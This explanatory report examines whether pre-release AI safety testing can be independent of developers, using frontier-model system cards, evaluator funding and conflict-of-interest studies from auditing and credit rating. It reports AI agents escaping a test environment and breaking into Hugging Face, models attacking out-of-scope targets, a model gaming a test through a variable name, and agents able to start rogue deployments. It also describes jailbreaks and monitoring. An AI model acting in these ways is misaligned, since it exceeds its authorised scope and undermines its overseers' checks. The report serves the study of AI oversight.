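# Can AI safety testing before release be independent when testers and developers share incentives?

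## What do red-teaming, evaluation, audit and certification each claim to show?

Pre-release safety testing is the set of checks an AI company runs, or lets others run, on a new model before the public can use it. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build. Testers want to know whether a model could help someone produce a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users or oversteps its instructions, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. The developer's own staff test first, and outside organisations have also tested some models since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023. The public learns the results mainly from a system card, a document the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

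People sometimes use the terms red-teaming, evaluation, audit and certification interchangeably, but each involves a different claim and needs different evidence.

### What each activity can establish

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Red teams often look for a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets round a model's training to refuse. Finding one proves that the flaw exists, and the developer can reproduce it from the transcript. If the team finds nothing, that proves very little unless one knows how hard it tried and what it could see of the system.

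Four private firms attacked the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the firms' access in detail but does not give their names or the hours they spent. They worked through a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's internal red team could also read the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. That team found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The two results are not strictly comparable, since OpenAI gives no severity rating for the internal finds, but they suggest that limited access can do much to explain why testers find nothing.

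An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. One test in Astra's card has 322 virology questions. Each gives a laboratory scenario and a list of statements, and a model scores only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. This is evidence that Astra beats most virologists at questions of this kind, but it takes a further inference to conclude that Astra could guide a novice through real laboratory work. OpenAI describes its decision to treat the model as high-risk in biology as a precaution that later laboratory studies might overturn.

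A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because the model may have refused to answer or the tester's efforts to bring out its full ability, known as elicitation, may have failed. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, below the expert mark of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The way refusals are scored can therefore determine whether the same test run puts a model above or below the expert mark. For some tests, OpenAI avoids this problem by using a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It describes all its capability results as a lower bound.

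An audit checks a company's claims and practices against evidence and a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit may use both, and it can cover matters that no test of a model can, such as whether managers pressed a safety team to sign off early, how well the company guards its models against theft, and what it does with systems it never releases. An audit is only as demanding as its standard, and without an agreed one, an auditor can do little more than hold a company to its own promises.

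In certification, a body formally states that a product or organisation meets a standard. Conformity assessment, a term from EU law, is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. A certificate needs a written standard, a pass mark and an issuer whom others trust. It applies to the product as it was when examined, which is a serious limit for AI because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

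### Validity, independence and assurance

Older inspection trades sort tests by who performs them. In a first-party test, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party test, the tester has an interest in the transaction, as when a buyer inspects a supplier's goods. A third-party tester has no stake in the outcome. AI developers apply the third label to almost every outsider, though it does not always fit. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, applies it to experts who design tests for a developer's internal use, work that its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls "supplementation". The contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) call the outside evaluator "Supplier". These names do not show how far payment and access compromise such evaluators.

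The label also makes it easy to confuse three properties of a test. Validity is how well a result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Independence is freedom from financial, commercial, career and access pressures to reach a favourable finding. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to someone who cannot check it personally.

A test's validity and its independence are separate properties. OpenAI retired a protein-design test after its staff read the transcripts and saw that some versions of the model had used the name of a software variable, which included the words "single_true", to work out how many correct answers to expect. The developer caught this failure of validity without outside help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with no product to sell, but its independence did not settle doubts about the validity of its own test. It built a simulated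 hacking exercise for Astra and then warned that its evidence would be notably weaker if the model misbehaved only when it had correctly guessed that the targets were fake.

Even a sound test by a disinterested tester gives readers little reason for confidence if they see only the score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared system cards with a reporting checklist. The report on OpenAI's o3 met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. Those models are now old, but in late September 2026 Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that "transparency is quite poor overall right now."

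### Who does the testing

Several kinds of organisation test frontier models:

- Internal teams at each developer have the deepest access and run the tests on which the company bases its risk classification.
- Irregular, a security company that works under contract, tests hacking ability; in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* it reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
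- Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators under a partnership announced in mid-September 2026.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests how far models can act on their own; TIME reported in 2024 that Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI, partly because she wanted a neutral tester to exist.
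- Apollo Research looks for scheming, that is, strategic deception and sabotage by the model.
- Transluce researches AI evaluation, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, measures whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe.
- AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*; its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

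### One model from first test to release

OpenAI had already written the rules it applied to Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and ties safeguards to each. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only the goal. OpenAI also chooses which scores count as warning signs in individual tests. For its newest biology tests, it chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the results preliminary.

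OpenAI first tested Astra before any outsider was involved in the release decision. Staff could use the model only after it passed a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions. Internal experts then had it attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel without giving it hints. Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, though against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It compromised the kernel within 12 hours. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed the model to be Critical and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. By then it had held back parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen and test those safeguards, as Axios (2026) also reported in *"Welcome to the AGI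 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

Outside evaluators chose their own methods, within the time and access that OpenAI gave them. Apollo had three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. SecureBio agreed to five business days but got four, according to its own disclosure, which NPR reported. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving as an agent. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which on its own might have supported a lower classification, but OpenAI relied on its internal experts' more alarming result.

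OpenAI made the release decision itself, though outside findings could inform it. Staff compiled a confidential report on the safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, used it to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject such recommendations, then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

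OpenAI wrote the system card, including the summaries of the outsiders' findings, and published it with the model on 3 September. It has since revised the card several times. On 9 September it added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and on 22 September it corrected health-test scores that a faulty configuration had distorted.

### Why the developers' association wants both kinds of test

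The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment complements a developer's internal testing and governance but does not replace them, partly because internal teams know their systems and how they built them. Repeating a test takes time and computing power, and an outsider may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Some of the infrastructure may be too sensitive to share. Few organisations can do such work securely, and few experts combine skill in elicitation with knowledge of a field such as virology. Without common technical standards, two outsiders' results may also be hard to compare.

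According to the Forum, outsiders can confirm the developer's work, check it by different methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. OpenAI sought confirmation for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had retrained the model for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to criticise the method instead. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for declining some of their suggestions.

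The tests of Astra are a good example of checking a result by different methods. OpenAI planted decoy targets beside very hard hacking tasks, and Astra attacked none of the decoys. AISI tested for the same tendency to go out of bounds in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went after out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI's doubt about whether Astra had recognised the simulation applies to these numbers. Even so, OpenAI's result alone would have given readers too favourable a picture.

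The Forum represents the companies being tested, so its conclusions should be treated with caution. But Brundage and colleagues, who want far deeper outside scrutiny than exists today, agree that auditing complements internal safety work. They disagree with the Forum about who sets the terms. In the Forum's account, developers bring in outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to be informative. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the criteria themselves, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification.

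### Does anyone certify a frontier model as safe?

No body certifies models, and there is no agreed standard for a certificate to attest to. The Forum wrote in August 2025 that standards for accrediting evaluators were at an early stage, and Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Several evaluators have since adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for their own work, such as adequate time and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but does not set a pass mark for models.

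People who speak as if a model had been certified usually mean something less than certification. They may mean that the developer judged the model's safeguards adequate under its own framework, as OpenAI did with Astra. They may mean that a respected institute tested the model, as AISI did with Astra, though AISI stated that it made no claims about how well Astra can be monitored overall. Or they may mean a promise, such as the voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" in the document that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

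OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the difference between testing a model and certifying it. AISI had examined the model before launch, and OpenAI reported that it had since fixed a problem with the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe.

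## In what ways do testers depend on the developers they test?

Most people who could check a developer's claims about a model need something from that developer. Employees need their jobs, and outside evaluators may need a contract, computing power or permission to test the next model. This dependence gives testers reasons to be lenient, which differ between a salaried red team, a large consultancy and a nonprofit that refuses developers' money. It doesn't prove that any particular finding is wrong, and how much it biases verdicts has to be measured.

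### Employment and equity

Internal testers depend most on the developer, which sets their pay and can dismiss them. AI companies also commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a tester can lose money by finding a problem that delays a profitable model. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An outside evaluator that hires them may therefore have staff whose savings depend on the company they are testing.

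A developer could bar the people who assess risk from holding its shares. The usual objection is that safety work would then pay much less than work on making models more capable, and that some strong researchers would avoid it.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who, a spokesperson told CNBC (2026), had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Developers have good reasons to control confidential material, and outsiders cannot yet judge who is right. But Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If staff believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

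### Fees, and the money that replaces them

Some evaluators charge developers for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should follow the model of larger, established industries and earn a fair market rate. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules make it hard for a developer to buy a particular result, but evaluators still want to be hired again, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose someone else next time.

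Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator directly. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) names the evaluator as Accenture, Faculty's parent company. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, a figure that does not represent Accenture's fee.

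A developer can also pay for the test itself. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the set for its o3 model. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. This doesn't show that the score was inflated, but people who read the first results could not take OpenAI's involvement into account.

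METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It took no payment from OpenAI in August 2026, when two METR staff members and a contractor helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits, has received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Brundage says these people know where the problems are and want more accountability. AVERI researches standards and does not plan to conduct audits itself, so a donor's employer would not be its client.

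Charitable funding has grown quickly. An early large sum came from The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, announced that the group was backing its joint testing project with METR. For comparison, the table includes Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries.

| Recipient | Amount | What the amount represents | Reported by |
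|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and METR together | about $38 million | Commitment to a joint project, October 2024 | RAND |
| METR | $13.6 million | Total contributions in 2024 | CNBC |
| METR | about $71 million | Commitments over six months, announced August 2026 | CNBC |
| AVERI | $7.5 million | Raised by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million for two years | Kahn |
| Vals AI | $40 million | Investment round announced in August 2026 | CNBC |

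One of METR's two figures counts a year's contributions and the other counts promises that donors may pay over a longer period, so the two are not directly comparable. But they do suggest that an evaluator can grow without charging the companies it tests. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands.

### Other business with the developer

Accenture was already Anthropic's business partner when it became its evaluator. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice dedicated to Anthropic's Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Accenture has both roles. Accenture now earns money both by helping companies adopt Claude and by testing whether Claude is safe, so a damaging report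 could hurt Accenture's own sales even if Anthropic didn't complain.

Accenture works with many industries and so knows how companies use AI in practice, which Anthropic gives as a benefit for safety testing. This is a reason to think Accenture competent, but it doesn't show that Accenture is independent. Accenture is less reliant on a single developer because it also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). But a second partner helps little if a bad finding would make customers wary of AI in general. Anthropic has said that the evaluation deal is not exclusive and that it will name further evaluators (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI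 researchers signed a public letter that would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with developers.

An evaluator may also hope that a developer will buy it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is right, the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values staying separate, but its owners would also know that a company they assess may be willing to pay billions for their shares. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract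 work.

Companies that sell training data and also rank models have a related conflict. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) used Scale AI as an example and asked whether such a company could favour its customers unintentionally. They simulated two data companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. Both companies then judged the two copies on 805 new queries. The Claude judge preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers about 61% of the time, while the GPT-4o judge preferred that copy only 49% of the time. Neither judge had leaked any test questions, so the result shows that a judge can favour a customer's model simply because its training data reflects the judge's preferences. The experiment used AI models in place of human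 annotators and measured general preference, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a safety test.

### Access to the next model, and free computing power

An evaluator that takes no money still needs access to the model. Developers grant it voluntarily before release, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side," as former METR researcher Lawrence Chan put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods and limited connections to the models.

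In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that METR's need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR let any company withdraw without public notice until that company approved the use of its information, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

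METR stands by its conclusions, including its finding that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's need for access did not stop it from publishing an alarming conclusion, but by its own account that need did affect which details readers saw.

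Testers can also benefit from free computing power. Developers charge customers by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, but METR uses "significant free tokens" from the companies it tests. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier METR statement that companies had provided computing credits without any formal arrangement for testing. It is hard to call the tokens used in tests a gift, because an evaluator that had to pay for them would probably run fewer tests. But METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering, and it would have to pay for those if a developer withdrew them.

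### Shared funders and movement of staff

A donor can also link an evaluator to a developer by funding one and investing in the other. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately relied on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without checking whether it was true. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Bass claimed that this wealth supported METR through the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

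Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though the list is not complete. The alleged funding route is therefore unproven. Even if someone proved it, they would still have to show that a donor so far from the work had affected a test. The general risk remains, because a foundation that holds a developer's shares has more to give away when the developer does well, and an evaluator's ban on corporate donations does not cover gifts from such a foundation.

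People also move between testers and developers. Beth Barnes left OpenAI before she founded METR, and Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI. Such founders know how developers work and where to look for problems, and some leave because they want more outside scrutiny. Movement from testers to developers is more worrying, because a tester who may apply to OpenAI or Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing them. Few people have the skills to audit a frontier model, and Kahn reports that developers often hire them away with lucrative offers. Barnes writes that METR has to compete with developers for the same staff.

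### Where influence can enter a test

A tester who depends on the developer can produce a reassuring report without lying. Every test involves decisions on which reasonable people differ, and a tester who wants to please the developer can make each of them in the developer's favour.

The first decision is which risks to examine. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, covered the model's ability to speed up AI research. METR stated that it had not assessed the model's alignment, but a reader who learns only that METR tested the model may assume a much wider check.

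Someone must then choose the score that counts as a warning. On OpenAI's virology test, a model that scored 27% would beat the average virologist without counting as a warning. The choice of warning score made no difference for GPT-6 Astra, but it could change the result for a weaker model.

Elicitation gives a tester even more room, because nobody can easily tell how much effort was enough. Some limits on that effort come from the developer. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its cap on requests. Cost is another limit. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder hacking test around unpublished software flaws, which can each cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments buy them. An evaluator with a small budget may settle for an easier test that is less informative about the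 best models.

The developer usually decides how long outsiders have to test a model. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing periods from months to days, and some testers told Axios in 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks. The reasons are partly practical, since nobody can test the final version of a model until it exists, and each extra week of testing delays a product that competitors may be about to match. But a short test tends to favour the developer, because testers have less time to find faults, and "no serious problem found" is still accurate if they miss one.

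The point at which testers stop can change their results. Suppose each attempt at a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, independently of the other attempts. The chance that a tester sees no success in *n* attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 attempts and about 5% for 300. A tester who stops after 50 will therefore probably report that the safeguards held. Real attacks are less regular, because testers learn from their failures, but two honest teams could still reach opposite results on the same model by stopping at different points. A developer that repairs each fault and retests until a round finds nothing also benefits from choosing when to stop, unless it reports every round.

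Developers can also influence how testers word their findings. METR conducted its Opus 5.5 evaluation without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Such a review can correct errors and remove dangerous details. It also lets the developer argue for "limited evidence of" instead of the evaluator's "signs of", and an evaluator who needs access next year may not think one phrase is worth disputing.

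Finally, developers can limit what testers publish. In METR's four-company assessment, participants could remove or anonymise any of their unpublished information. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it reports that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. The agreement also allowed a company to withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. If one had done so, readers would have seen a report on three companies with no sign that there had been a fourth.

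### What a developer loses from a dangerous release

These pressures all favour release, but a developer also has reasons to want to find problems before its customers do. A serious accident could drive customers away, bring lawsuits and invite regulation. Kahn describes how insurers and investors may come to demand audits, and how shareholders could sue a publicly traded company that had neglected audits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believes that safety is each company's responsibility and that a company without confidence in a product should not release it. On this view, the developer has the strongest interest in an honest test.

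OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 gives that view some support. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. Reuters reported this, citing The Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The testers depended on OpenAI for their pay, but their findings still reached the decision-makers and led them to stop a flagship product. OpenAI had also relied on its own experts' more alarming result when it placed the previous Astra model in its highest cybersecurity category. Both decisions are some evidence against the claim that internal testing is merely for show.

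The shelving is weaker evidence about other kinds of risk. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and enters systems it should leave alone, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model. Safety and sales can conflict when a model works well for almost every customer but could help one of them make a biological weapon, because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything. The timing also makes it hard to generalise from this case. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and the company was under much closer public scrutiny than usual. It may have acted on the test results alone, or it may have judged that another incident would be too damaging.

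One cancelled release also cannot show how a developer treats the results it keeps private. Suppose ten models produced worrying results in internal tests, and the company shelved one and released the other nine after relaxing a threshold or repeating a test. The public would see a single cancellation, just as it would if only one model had ever produced a worrying result and the company had shelved it at once. To tell the two cases apart, an outsider would need a record of all the tests, including those for models released without any public sign of trouble.

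## How far does such dependence bias a verdict?

Measuring a tester's bias requires finding the right answer without relying on the tester. Nobody has yet done this for AI evaluators, and it would take at least a second test of the same models by someone with no stake in the result. Researchers have come much closer in other industries where a company chooses and pays its own inspector. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

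### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires a private audit firm, which visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement, and the factories and auditors agreed that they were unreliable. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

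Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of these at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
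- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

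Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% of the plants above it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. They also missed very low pollution at some plants. This pattern suggests that many auditors wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

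Across all the pollutants, about 56% of re-checked readings at these plants met the limit, while the auditors had reported that about 85% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never invented a violation, these averages imply that about 34% of the readings they reported as compliant under the old system were really violations, compared with about 8% under the new one.

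Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the new system. This makes it unlikely that reporting improved only because better auditors joined the new system. But the reform did not end false reporting. At plants in the new system, 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

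About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the four economists' own research network, gives the fall as 28%. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The size of the average fall also depends partly on a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. When the researchers capped such readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

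Every plant in the new system received all the changes, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution in these plants jumped when it began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but there was no randomised comparison to confirm this. The researchers expected the parts to depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a side payment for a good reading. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

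Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment and double-checking, which were part of what the researchers had tested. The experiment can't establish how well this reduced version works across a whole state, and a two-year trial couldn't show whether the people doing the double-checks would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

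### Credit ratings before and after the borrower paid

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its grades until July 1974, when it began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. Researchers can therefore compare the two agencies' grades for the same bond, first when only Moody's depended on issuers' fees and then when both agencies did.

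Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save the issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. It occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

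This is good evidence that the source of payment changed the grades, but it doesn't prove that the new grades were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compares ratings with later defaults and concludes that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them. One possible reason is that issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired. A dependent tester may therefore be both more generous and better informed. This matters for AI because evaluators also depend on developers for information.

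Evidence from the years around the 2008 financial crisis is less favorable to the agencies. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage-backed securities. The settlements don't show how much of the inflation came from fees and how much from poor models of the housing market. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, addressed this question more directly by comparing two teams within one agency. The surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Since both teams had the same employer, a team's closeness to the business seems to have affected its judgments.

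Ownership can have a similar effect to fees. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the decade after the agency sold shares to the public, when two investment companies together owned about 23.5% of it. Relative to S&P, Moody's gave more favourable grades to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size of the investment and how long they had held it.

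Changing who pays may also just change who benefits from the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants rated companies on behalf of investors, and attributes part of the bias in their ratings to the position their client held. The setting was artificial, so the result is a warning about investor payment and not an estimate of its effect in real markets.

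### Bias that auditors do not notice

Someone judging whether an ambiguous result is worrying may favour a client without realising it, whereas an auditor who invents a smoke reading knows it is false.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems for which the rules had no clear answer. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half to imagine that they were working for an outside investor. Those in the auditor role approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor role. When participants gave their own valuations of the items, the two groups differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

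An eight-point gap is modest, but the experiment gave auditors very little reason to take sides, since there was no real client and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The participants also had reason to be careful. They had recently moved from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form stated that the study was about auditor independence. But they faced no risk of a lawsuit, and that risk might have made real auditors stricter.

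In a second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and their two advisers, one for each side. The advisers gave public advice on the value of a fictional company, and then a private estimate that only the experimenter saw. They could earn extra money if the private estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had set. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The gap persisted among advisers paid a flat fee, who gained nothing by favouring their clients.

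In a further experiment, all advisers received a flat fee, but their private estimates still differed by about $5 million. The researchers let them bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', and 57% did, but only 25% of the estimates were that close. Advisers in both experiments admitted to some bias when asked, but underestimated it. They may also have wanted their private estimates to match advice they had already given in public. Even so, the results suggest that evaluators paid from a neutral fund would still be somewhat biased if they worked closely with the developer's staff.

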